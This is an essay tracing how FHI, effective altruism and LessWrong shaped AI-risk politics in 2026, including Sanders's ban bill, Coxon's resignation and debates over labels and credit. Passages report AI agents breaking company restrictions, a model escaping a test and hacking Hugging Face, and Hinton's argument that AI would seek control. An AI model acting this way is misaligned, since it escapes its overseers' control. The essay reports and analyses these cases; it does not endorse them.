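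The meeting happened, but Sanders probably didn't get the idea there. He had already written of "a very real fear" that a superintelligent AI could take control of the planet from humans in *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, published in late 2025. Gambino's *'Slow this thing down'* reports that when Sanders spoke at Stanford in February, he had just held a series of meetings with industry leaders, whom he did not name. Yudkowsky was one of several people Sanders heard from, and Sanders already distrusted the technology companies.

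On 29 April Sanders brought American and Chinese researchers together for a panel at the Capitol, where he compared the industry to "a runaway train with no brakes" (Broadband Breakfast, *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*, 2026). Tegmark took part. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna think that talk of extinction flatters the companies and hides the harm they do now. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026), they called the panel the latest stop on Sanders's "descent into doomerism".

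On 3 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules, and anyone who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

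*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which might describe some existing models. The second covers systems able to carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". AI safety researchers have used that expression for years, and it has no obvious source in labour politics, where Sanders spent his career.

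Sanders made the case for the bill without mentioning any of the three groups. His office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* relies on recent accidents, such as the discovery in July that over 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents had got onto the internet and worked together to break the company's restrictions. Sanders also holds the companies to their own promises, such as Anthropic's 2023 statement that it would pause if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. Anthropic made that promise with advice from the evaluators who later became METR, a group that began inside Christiano's research centre. So Sanders was partly using the safety community's ideas, which had reached him through the companies.

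### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Five days after Sanders announced the bill, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Stanciuc (2026) set out his reasoning in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate, though he did not call it fake. His reason was that researchers who could see the danger kept going for fear that a competitor would move faster. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

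Commentators soon looked for the source of Coxon's fears. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'* stressed his formative years among London's rationalists, while Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, described him as part of an effective altruist network.

The order of events suggests that neither Bostrom nor the rationalists had convinced Coxon that making AI models more capable was intolerable before he took a job doing it. According to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher*, he came across Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school. In 2016 he watched a DeepMind program beat a champion at the board game Go, and in 2020 he was amazed by OpenAI's GPT-3. Only after university did he join the London rationalists and live at Newspeak House, a shared house and venue. In 2023 he went to OpenAI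 to make models more capable, expecting governments to slow things down if they had to.

The events of summer 2026 changed his mind. In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported similar incidents, and in late August METR found that the OpenAI case was worse than people had thought. During a walk in Berkeley, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI colleague, urged him to quit. He had probably learned how to interpret such news from Bostrom's book and his London friends. But that doesn't explain his decision to leave, since Hubinger, who once worked at MIRI, believes much the same and stayed.

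Coxon's influence on the public needs a separate explanation. He had fewer than a hundred followers on X, so it surely helped that people in AI safety spread his post within minutes, but they had spread similar posts before. Lichtenberg (2026) compared the view counts in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike, who had worked on AI safety at FHI, got 6.1 million when he left OpenAI in 2024 with nearly the same complaint. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, got about one million.

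Lichtenberg's main explanation is that Americans had turned against data centres. Majorities began to oppose them in February and March 2026, and by September 77% of people in one poll were worried about rising electricity bills. He also suggests that people believed the warning partly because they kept seeing it. That can happen whether a warning is true or false, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he is right. Lichtenberg says less about the break-ins, which may have mattered more. Leike had asked people to imagine an AI escaping human control, but by the time Coxon wrote, several companies had admitted that it had happened.

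### From advisers to voters

In August 2026 Salon ran an article headlined *Bernie Sanders' AI warnings are being ignored in the Senate* (2026). Within about two days of Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, had reported that Sanders would hold a briefing for senators of both parties. The following week Sanders was due to appear with Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, to call for curbs on AI. Javaid and Huo (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, noted that the two men wanted very different laws.

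In 2023, by contrast, officials in London and Washington acted with little pressure from voters, on the advice of people they had hired or already trusted. FHI had trained some of those advisers and effective altruist donors had paid for others, while LessWrong influenced officials mostly indirectly. The public heard first from famous scientists, in letters that FLI and the Center for AI Safety organised, and then from Yudkowsky. By September 2026, senators were reacting to something their constituents had already read, and the most persuasive messengers were employees of the AI companies.

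The experts senators called on had changed less. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the speakers for 16 September as Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in and had earlier spent years at Open Philanthropy. Afterwards, Tegmark told Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, that lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously, and proposed an AI regulator modelled on the one that approves medicines.

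In early December Sanders told TMZ that he was continuing because the possibility of AI wiping out humanity was too serious to ignore, even if the experts who had warned him turned out to be wrong (*Bernie Sanders Warns A.I. Could Wipe Out Humanity*, 2026). Karnofsky had reasoned in much the same way when he made AI risk a priority in 2016, but TMZ, a celebrity news site, brought the argument to people who had never heard of him.

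## Why commentators treat the three groups as one

In September 2026, while senators were asking for briefings, other people were looking for someone to blame for the alarm. The Trump administration blamed effective altruism. Talking Points Memo, an American political news site, blamed effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism together, and a writer in the British magazine *Prospect* blamed the AI companies. Some of the confusion is excusable, because FHI, effective altruism and LessWrong had a lot in common.

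### A blog, an office and some of the same people

The oldest link is the blog Overcoming Bias. Sandberg lists it among FHI's outreach work and calls it "a seed" for LessWrong. A profile of Robin Hanson on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical research, describes Overcoming Bias as FHI's own blog, with Hanson as lead editor. Hanson gives a different account in a short autobiography, where he wrote that getting tenure in 2005 left him free to start blogging and that he became a research associate at FHI at about the same time. These accounts are compatible if FHI sponsored a blog that Hanson and Yudkowsky mostly wrote.

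Several people also worked in more than one group.

| Person | FHI | Effective altruism | LessWrong and MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | Researcher; wrote *The Precipice* (2020) there | Co-founded Giving What We Can (2009) | No formal post |
| Carl Shulman | Research associate; published with Bostrom from 2012 | Adviser to Open Philanthropy | MIRI research fellow; LessWrong author |
| Nick Beckstead | Research fellow; co-wrote policy reports (2014) | First American chapter of Giving What We Can (2010); Open Philanthropy; head of the FTX Future Fund (2022) | Posted on LessWrong (2013) |
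| Luke Muehlhauser | No post; wrote an article with Bostrom (2014) | Open Philanthropy from 2015 | Ran MIRI from 2011 to 2015; LessWrong author |
| Stuart Armstrong | AI safety researcher from 2011 | No formal post | Frequent LessWrong author; MIRI published his book *Smarter Than Us* (2014) |
| Anders Sandberg | Early hire; stayed until 2024 | No formal post | Early contributor to Overcoming Bias |

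Shulman, Beckstead and Muehlhauser all went on to advise on grants or make them, so the overlap was greatest among the people who decided where money went. But these six are the best-known cases, most of their rows have a gap, and FHI alone had about 40 staff at its peak.

FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism worked closely and shared an office, according to the Longterm Wiki. They also jointly ran the Global Priorities Project to advise governments on dangerous new technologies. A 2014 FHI report on the subject had seven authors, including Bostrom, Ord, Beckstead and William MacAskill, and a civil servant reading it would have had no reason to ask which group it came from.

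The groups also shared donors, though in very different proportions. By mid-2022, LessWrong and the team that runs it had received over $2.3 million from Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, $2 million from the FTX Future Fund and $760,000 from Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum, effective altruism's discussion site. FHI had received over $20 million from Open Philanthropy and nearly $250,000 from Tallinn's fund.

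This money came late in FHI's history. According to Sandberg, 60% of its funding between 2005 and 2016 came from the Martin School at Oxford, 20% from the insurer Amlin and 20% from private donors. Bostrom had finished *Superintelligence* years before Open Philanthropy became FHI's main funder, so shared funding can't explain why he and Yudkowsky made similar arguments.

### Where they differed

FHI's researchers looked for important questions that nobody was studying, tried to show that progress was possible, and hoped to hand the work on to others. So they also studied subjects far from AI, such as alien civilisations and the computer models insurers use for catastrophes. One of their methods was exploratory engineering, in which a researcher applies known physics to a machine that nobody can build yet. The result is a minimum estimate of what future technology could do.

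Effective altruists start from a limited budget and ask where it will do the most good. In a paper on global health, Ord showed that programmes differ so much in the good they do per pound that a donor who ignores the difference could lose 99% of the possible benefit. On LessWrong, writers usually start from a mistake the reader is likely to make. Ord fitted in equally well at FHI and in effective altruism, so these differences in approach don't divide people into separate groups.

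Members also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Ord's estimate of one in ten is well below that of Scott Alexander, who has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three, without giving a date. Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic than either. Many effective altruists work on malaria or farm animals and never have to decide how dangerous AI is.

The three groups differ most in their attitudes to powerful institutions. FHI wanted to advise governments, although Sandberg admits that it neglected the politics of its own university. Open Philanthropy tried to influence OpenAI from its board, while Yudkowsky wants governments to shut down such companies' research. Even people who came to AI risk through Yudkowsky's essays disagree with one another. Tallinn, who was one of them, led Anthropic's first funding round.

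### "ERL" and the search for a parent

On 17 September, nine days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Talking Points Memo published the article that introduced "ERL", for effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism. The writer admitted lacking the background to judge AI and having been only "loosely aware" of the first two movements until then. The writer argued that the three, at least in their popular versions, are a mixture of absurd ideas, and found it troubling that so many people who predict disaster come from that world.

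The article is right that these circles overlap and are prominent in AI companies, but wrong to give the rationalists a special interest in extinctions that might be centuries or even millions of years away. The best-known argument for caring about a future that distant is in Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. A civilisation that spread through space could support an enormous number of good lives. Each year of delay loses some of those lives, but extinction would lose all of them, so someone who wants the most total wellbeing should put safety ahead of speed. MacAskill and others later built longtermism on similar reasoning. Someone who gives future generations no weight could still accept Yudkowsky's warning, because he thinks AI may kill people who are alive today.

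Other writers disagree about which movement produced which. When FHI closed in April 2024, *The Guardian* described effective altruism as having emerged from the institute. That account fits Ord and the shared office, but it leaves out GiveWell, which two former hedge fund employees started in New York and which eventually became the source of most of the movement's money.

Johnson (2026), in *Effective Altruism, AI, and Heresy*, traced effective altruism to the rationalists instead, calling rationalism its "philosophical foundation". This is hard to reconcile with the influence of Peter Singer, who was arguing for giving to distant strangers before Yudkowsky was born. The newsletter also describes Yudkowsky as running LessWrong, but Oliver Habryka's team has run it since 2017. Johnson did notice that some rationalists want to speed AI up, which better-known writers have missed.

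The confusion predates the events of 2026. In the subtitle of *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), Current Affairs blamed "so-called rationalists" for a "disturbing secular religion", although Oxford philosophers had developed both ideas in the title. The essay opens with a remark by Tallinn that climate change would be an existential risk only in a runaway scenario. Tallinn was a reasonable example because he had close ties to both Yudkowsky's circle and the academic study of existential risk, but those ties don't show which movement came first.

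Commentators probably make many of these mistakes because they write quickly. Axios published its explainer on effective altruism the day after Trump called the danger from AI a hoax. Finding out who worked where, and when, takes longer than a day, and the answer would seldom change a news story's main point.

### TESCREAL

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, proposed a broader label, TESCREAL, in 2023. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect people to create superhuman intelligence fairly soon, and extropians and cosmists hope that humanity's descendants will spread through space in new forms.

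Unlike the writer who coined "ERL", Gebru and Torres had studied these movements for years. Gebru's institute presents their 2024 paper, on a page called *The TESCREAL Bundle*, as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. They argue that the values behind this goal are rooted in the eugenics movement of twentieth-century Britain and America. For example, the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also a president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres think that many of the eugenicists' prejudices survive among people trying to build AGI, and that the systems these people build harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They say that talk of "safety" and of "benefiting humanity" helps the builders avoid being held responsible.

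Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead of AGI. Jaiswal (2025), summarising *The TESCREAL Bundle*, explains that AGI has "undefined" applications, and that engineers can't write a safety test for a machine without knowing what it is for. This is a serious argument, and it would be just as strong if transhumanism had no links to eugenics. It also implies that nobody should be building AGI now, a conclusion Yudkowsky shares.

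The most careful reply is Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay for *Asterisk*, a magazine with effective altruist backing. Brennan accepts that the label identifies something real. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both believe that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that AI will do much to shape it. They disagree about what to do: Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that people who delay it will be responsible for deaths. An outsider listening to Silicon Valley is like a medieval peasant who hears Republicans and Democrats arguing and notices that they agree about elections and free speech.

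Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held them all. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to live for ever or settle other planets. Torres also takes strange thought experiments as evidence of what people would do, but philosophers of every school invent repugnant cases to test their principles. In practice, large effective altruist donors divide their money between present and future people. Brennan thinks the real dispute is over the factual question of whether AI might kill everyone within 30 years, which determines whether it deserves more attention than climate change.

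That last point holds for anyone who thinks disaster is fairly likely. But for someone who puts the chance at one in a million, whether to spend anything on preventing it may depend on the value of future generations, so Torres is right that the philosophy can matter.

The label is most historically accurate for the early years, when Bostrom and Yudkowsky were on the transhumanist mailing lists and Shane Legg was reading Ray Kurzweil, the best-known singularitarian. It is less accurate for effective altruism, which entered AI mainly by funding safety research. Gebru and Torres set out to explain why people want to build AGI, so a single label for both builders and objectors suits their purpose, but it doesn't show which movement persuaded a particular minister or funded a particular laboratory.

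### Did the AI companies spread the story?

The science writer Philip Ball offered a rival explanation in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in *Prospect* on 7 October 2026. He argues that the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story on the public. The companies have encouraged people to believe that unusually clever men are creating something beyond ordinary understanding, so a warning that the product could end the world flatters its makers. Ball complains that journalists who reported the remarks of Coxon and his colleague Evan Hubinger asked very little about where the pair's ideas came from, and assumed that people who build AI must know best.

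The dates are evidence that the companies did not originate the argument, because their founders heard it from outsiders. Ball himself mentions Bostrom's 2014 book, which came out before OpenAI existed. Not everyone who warns about AI risk profits from it, either. Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely, and Yudkowsky's proposals would put the companies out of business.

Ball is more convincing about how the story spread. When the heads of the leading companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction and told Rishi Sunak that AI might be dangerous, they gave the idea an audience that FHI never had. Talking Points Memo described a subculture influencing the industry, while Ball describes the industry influencing the public. Both accounts can be true because they cover different stages.

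### Who gains from a single label

Trump's officials had a practical reason to name one culprit. On 14 September 2026, Trump told the head of the chipmaker Nvidia that the idea of AI taking over was a hoax. The Department of War then posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that Emil Michael, a senior official at the department, called the ideology behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian". David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026), an article in a London student newspaper, reported that an account linked to the department announced on 16 September that the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country".

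Reporters soon found signs of a coordinated effort. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described officials casting effective altruists as the enemy. A week later, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that Trump's allies were trying to make Dario Amodei the face of "doomerism".

Beatrice Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, suggest that the aim was to discredit public worry about AI before it could lead to laws. Effective altruism is a convenient target because it has billionaire donors and a famous fraudster, and 70% of respondents to a 2024 survey of the movement leaned left. FHI had closed, and the rationalists had far less money to criticize. Attacking Steve Bannon, who wants curbs on AI but is not an effective altruist, would also have been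 awkward.

Far more people worry about AI risk than the label describes. In a *Politico* poll that Nolan and Forlini cite, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. That is well over 100 million adults, while effective altruists number in the tens of thousands worldwide.

Critics on the left accuse effective altruists of helping the AI companies, whereas officials accuse them of holding the companies back. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted. The photograph above the article shows Yudkowsky at a protest outside OpenAI's offices. The philosopher Alice Crary gave a talk in April 2026 titled *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*. Each charge fits some people in the movement, since some members work inside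 the companies and others campaign against them.

Some of these critics are also arguing over how legislators should spend their time. Bailey and Schneider, in *The real long-term dangers of AI*, report the accusation that longtermists and large technology companies talk about killer machines to distract regulators from issues such as data privacy. The position paper by AlgorithmWatch explains why the two sides find it hard to share the agenda. If extinction is a real possibility, it "dwarfs the significance of all other problems", so lawmakers who believe this will put work on discrimination by algorithms second. Tracing the fear of extinction to one odd subculture is a quick way to challenge that order without arguing about how likely extinction is.

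### Claiming a group and disowning it

Members of the groups have added to the confusion. Effective altruists were glad to be associated with Sam Bankman-Fried while he was rich and admired, but the connection embarrassed them after FTX collapsed in November 2022. A year later, when the movement badly needed successes to point to, Alexander claimed the whole field of AI safety for effective altruism in a post.

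Two descriptions of Anthropic's founders differ widely. Scribner wrote that neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist. Three days later Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, called the company "basically an EA organization" and Dario Amodei one of the very first effective altruists. Torres is more accurate about Dario's early history, since Dario signed the Giving What We Can pledge early on. But a signature from more than a decade ago doesn't make a company with thousands of employees part of a movement. Because pledges, jobs and grants have dates, they are better evidence of people's ties to effective altruism than what those people call themselves now.

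Defenders can also separate the movement's causes when it suits them. In October 2026 Singer's newsletter answered the administration with *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*. It rejected the charge, from a memo circulating in the White House, that effective altruists put "shrimp over families". It also pointed out that donors guided by evaluators such as GiveWell had sent $1.4 billion to charities that should save over 340,000 lives. Those donations are good evidence against the view that the movement despises the poor, but they don't address Trump's complaint, which was about AI.

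### Does it matter where an argument comes from?

The psychologist Steven Pinker had been sceptical about AI catastrophe since at least his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. On 20 September 2026 Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's posts, challenged him to a public debate. He accused Pinker of promoting claims that people fear AI only because they are male, or that nobody should trust them because of their "unconventional lifestyles". If Pinker did promote such claims, he was criticising the people who fear AI without addressing whether their fear is justified.

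Pinker declined the debate six days later. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), he objected that staged debates reward clever insults, and replied that criticising an idea is different from criticising a person. He still called most of the disaster scenarios preposterous, starting with the paperclip maximiser. He also described Alexander and himself as "both rationalists" who share a commitment to effective altruism, at least in the "lower-case versions" of the words, keeping the ideals without joining either group.

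Pinker argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can rise from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that his own argument requires much less than Pinker supposes. He wrote that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good reason to think progress will stop just short of human ability. He added that models that translate well also tend to write and forecast well, much as people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

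Alexander also reviewed Pinker's record. In 2022, when language models couldn't reliably add one trophy to two, Pinker doubted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, but they soon did. This clearly supports Alexander on this point. But the argument supports only the premise that machines can surpass people. It doesn't show what goals such machines would have, and Pinker's remark about experiments is still relevant to how fast they could improve.

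In November, Pinker (2026) replied at much greater length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* It opens with *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped to write, in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Pinker noted that 2027, which the scenario's authors had considered the single most likely year for the decisive advances, was about six weeks away. They had also said that their median forecasts were somewhat later.

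By this stage both men were mostly discussing evidence that anyone could check, and none of it depended on how rationalists live. A reader can test each step of an explicit argument without knowing who wrote it. Rejecting the argument because of its source is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

The source matters more when people have to rely on someone's judgement, as they do with Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%. One way to express this is:

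odds of danger after a warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if AI is dangerous ÷ chance of the warning if it is safe)

If members of a community would be equally likely to issue the warning whether or not it was true, the fraction is 1 and the warning should change nobody's mind. If they would be much less likely to issue it when AI was safe, the warning is strong evidence. Alexander's list of failed predictions is similarly relevant because it bears on how reliable Pinker is about AI, while a person's sex or living arrangements are little evidence of such reliability.

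Talking Points Memo's writer was more careful than the label "ERL" suggests. The writer saw the background of so many doomers as a reason for doubt, but warned that "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine".

The boundaries between the groups affect how much weight their agreement deserves. If Bostrom, an effective altruist donor and a LessWrong reader all say that AI is dangerous, the donor and the reader may both have learned it from Bostrom, so the three may not have reached that view independently. Treating everyone who worries about AI as an effective altruist causes the opposite error, because it includes Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who didn't need the movement to become worried. They spent their careers building neural networks, so their agreement adds more than another LessWrong reader's would. But they could have read *Superintelligence* too, so their views can't be treated as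 fully independent.

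## What would have happened without each group

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio might have become worried about AI even if Bostrom and Yudkowsky had never written about it. If so, the three groups deserve less counterfactual credit for AI risk awareness than their early start suggests. Counterfactual credit is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a contributor. Nobody can observe a world in which the Future of Humanity Institute never opened, but Hinton and Bengio have both described how they changed their minds.

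### Two ways to divide the credit

The simplest way to credit a contributor is to take the value of what happened and subtract the value of what would have happened without them. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) shows how this fails for calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at roughly the same time. If either man had never lived, the world would have got calculus from the other, so this method gives neither of them any credit. When a project needs two people, it instead credits each of them with the whole project.

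Sempere prefers the Shapley value. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, and according to Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, it has become central to the theory of cooperative games. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defined it by imagining that the contributors arrive one at a time in a random order, with every order equally likely. Each contributor gets credit for what they add to the people already there, averaged over all the orders:

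share of contributor i = average of [v(everyone before i, plus i) − v(everyone before i)]

Here v is the value a given set of people can produce by themselves. The shares always add up to the total, and two contributors who could replace each other get equal shares.

Suppose a research position in AI safety needs effective altruist money (E) and an argument that persuades the donor to spend it on AI. Either Yudkowsky (Y) or Bostrom (B) can supply the argument. The position is worth 1 if it exists and 0 if it doesn't, and each contributor's credit is the value lost by removing them. Without E there is no position, so E gets 1. Without Y, Bostrom still persuades the donor, so Y gets 0, and B gets 0 for the same reason.

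The Shapley values come from going through the six possible orders of arrival and noting whose arrival makes the post possible in each. In the order E, Y, B, the money is not enough by itself, Yudkowsky's arrival makes the post possible, and Bostrom arrives too late to add anything. The table shows this for three versions of the story.

| Order of arrival | Either writer will do | Bostrom's argument depends on Yudkowsky's and adds nothing | The post needs all three |
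|---|---|---|---|
| E, Y, B | Y | Y | B |
| E, B, Y | B | Y | Y |
| Y, E, B | E | E | B |
| Y, B, E | E | E | E |
| B, E, Y | E | Y | Y |
| B, Y, E | E | E | E |
| **Shapley shares** | **E 2/3, Y 1/6, B 1/6** | **E 1/2, Y 1/2, B 0** | **E 1/3, Y 1/3, B 1/3** |

If E needs only one of the two writers, Y or B (Bostrom), then E completes the post in four of the six possible orders of arrival, and Y and B complete it in one each. If B adds nothing, E and Y complete it in three each. If the post needs all three, the last to arrive completes it, so each does so in two. If we measured credit by removing one contributor at a time, all three would get full credit in that last case, which adds up to three posts when there is only one.

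Shapley analyzed a glove market with the same structure as the version where either writer is enough. One trader owns a right glove, two others own a left glove each, and a matched pair sells for $1. Shapley's method gives the owner of the right glove about 67 cents and the others about 17 cents each. He noted that under ordinary competition the left gloves would sell for nothing, because there are more of them than needed. Yudkowsky and Bostrom likewise get no credit if each is judged by what would change if he alone were removed.

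The arithmetic can't show which version is true, because that depends on whether Bostrom could have made his case without Yudkowsky and whether donors would have listened to only one of them. Bostrom was publishing on superintelligence by 1998, so he probably didn't just repeat Yudkowsky. Holden Karnofsky's change of mind looks most like the version that needs all three. He had been hearing the argument from Yudkowsky's circle since 2007 but made AI a priority only after seeing how people received Bostrom's book. But the book might have persuaded him even if he had never met Yudkowsky's friends. Jaan Tallinn, by contrast, began giving because of Yudkowsky's essays. The right split of credit differs from donor to donor, and a single figure for the whole field would hide this.

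Tallinn also shows that effective altruist money had substitutes. If either of two donors could pay for the post, and either of two writers could persuade them, removing any one person would change nothing. Judging by removal therefore gives all four no credit, although the post exists. The Shapley value gives each of them a quarter. With only one donor, adding writers shifts credit towards the donor. If there are three writers, any of whom could persuade the donor, the donor gets 3/4 and each writer 1/12, the same split that Sempere reports for an employer with three suitable applicants. So Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's shares depend partly on how many other people could have persuaded the same donors.

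The Shapley value also has a weakness, since each group's share depends on who counts as one contributor. Suppose the post needs all three groups, and someone then splits effective altruism into a donor and a careers adviser, both of them necessary. Each of the four contributors now gets 1/4, so effective altruism's total rises from 1/3 to 1/2 even though the history hasn't changed. Sempere found the same effect when he divided the Indian government into ten agencies that were all needed for a vaccination programme. Listing Yudkowsky, LessWrong and MIRI separately could raise the rationalists' share in the same way.

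Critics who draw on the philosopher Derek Parfit also point out that sharing credit can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a joint project produces 15 units of good, but only if two donors each give $1,000. Either donor could instead use the money to produce 10 units alone. If one has already given to the joint project, the other would add 15 units by joining, but a donor who expects only half the credit would count 7.5 and choose to produce 10 alone. Defenders reply that a gift already made should count as part of the background, so the second donor should count all 15 units.

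Anyone judging the three groups has to make a similar assumption about what would have happened anyway. If language models were coming regardless, and would have frightened people by themselves, the groups can claim credit only for what they added before or alongside the models. The best way to test this is to look at how leading researchers came to worry about AI.

### How Hinton came to worry

Hinton had heard the argument from Bostrom in person long before he began to warn the public. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes the two talking at a conference at the Royal Society in London. Hinton said he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and was pessimistic because political systems would use it to terrorise people. When the reporter asked whether an AI could be controlled, Hinton answered that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent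 ones. He already accepted an important part of the argument, but he saw it as a problem for later generations.

Hinton later told The Spectator Australia that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat". He said that a Google language model called PaLM shocked him because it could explain why a joke was funny. He also came to think that digital minds have an advantage over biological ones. Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* in May 2023 that Hinton had pointed out that many copies of a model can run on different computers, and that when one copy learns something, all the others can know it too. People have to teach one another slowly, in words.

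In The Diary Of A CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025), Hinton said that ChatGPT changed things for most people, but recognising this advantage changed them for him. He admitted that he had been slow and that others had recognised the danger 20 years earlier. He didn't name them, though Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both writing about it then. He did mention Yudkowsky in the same interview, as an example of someone who is too certain of disaster. His own gut feeling was that there was a 10 to 20% chance that AI would wipe people out.

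One of Hinton's arguments is very close to theirs. In the talk that Brown reported, he said that an AI able to set its own subgoals would soon find that "getting more control is a very good subgoal", since control helps with other goals. This is the fourth premise, instrumental convergence, which Omohundro and Bostrom had published years earlier. The reasoning is short enough for Hinton to have worked it out himself. He could also have learned it from Bostrom or from colleagues, and perhaps he no longer remembers where he got it.

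The groups may also have influenced Hinton's choice of subject. In an interview for the University of Edinburgh, he said that he left Google because he was old and used the occasion to warn people. He concentrated on the existential threat because people already recognised the other dangers, while many called this one "just science fiction". If nobody had been arguing that the threat was real, he would have had no dismissals to answer, and he might have spent more time on autonomous weapons or political repression.

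### How Bengio and Russell came to worry

Bengio's influences are easier to trace. He told Obsolete, in *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, that he first came across the idea about ten years before he began to warn people himself, and that some communities had been thinking about it for at least 15 years before that. One of his master's students, David Krueger, was very concerned about it at the time. Bengio didn't pay much attention because, like most of his colleagues, he thought the danger was far away.

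Bengio wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he next read a draft of Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which came out in 2019. He understood the argument about machines whose goals differ from people's, but he still expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, and he kept feeling good about his work. When ChatGPT appeared, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its abilities impressed him more than its failures reassured him. GPT-4 was even better at reasoning. He now put human-level AI 5 to 20 years away, with 90% confidence. He read more about AI safety only after that, and he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

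Russell's book and Krueger's persistence had therefore given Bengio the argument, and ChatGPT gave him a reason to apply it to his own lifetime. In the essay he also acknowledged smaller debts, thanking Krueger for his help and drawing on an observation by Allan Dafoe, who had worked at FHI, that caution means different things in science and in decision-making. A cautious scientist doesn't claim more than the evidence supports, whereas a cautious decision-maker prepares for a danger before anyone has proved it.

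Bengio told TIME that he and Hinton had reached very similar conclusions "without talking to each other". Their agreement lends weight to both men's views, because neither was copying the other. But both had come across the idea of AI risk by about 2015, so they may still have been influenced by Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

He gave a simpler account to Fortune in 2026, saying that he had started to understand the possibility of catastrophe only about three years earlier, when he felt "desperate" about where AI was heading. (He has since become more optimistic about finding a technical solution.) On its own, that interview would suggest that ChatGPT alone caused his concern. The essay is more detailed and he wrote it much closer to the events, so it is probably the better guide. It suggests that other people who credit ChatGPT may also have forgotten what they had read before.

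Bengio also needed a way to act on his worry. He told WNYC Studios that the unexpectedly fast progress from ChatGPT to GPT-4 motivated the open letter of March 2023. But the letter came from FLI, which had ties to both Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

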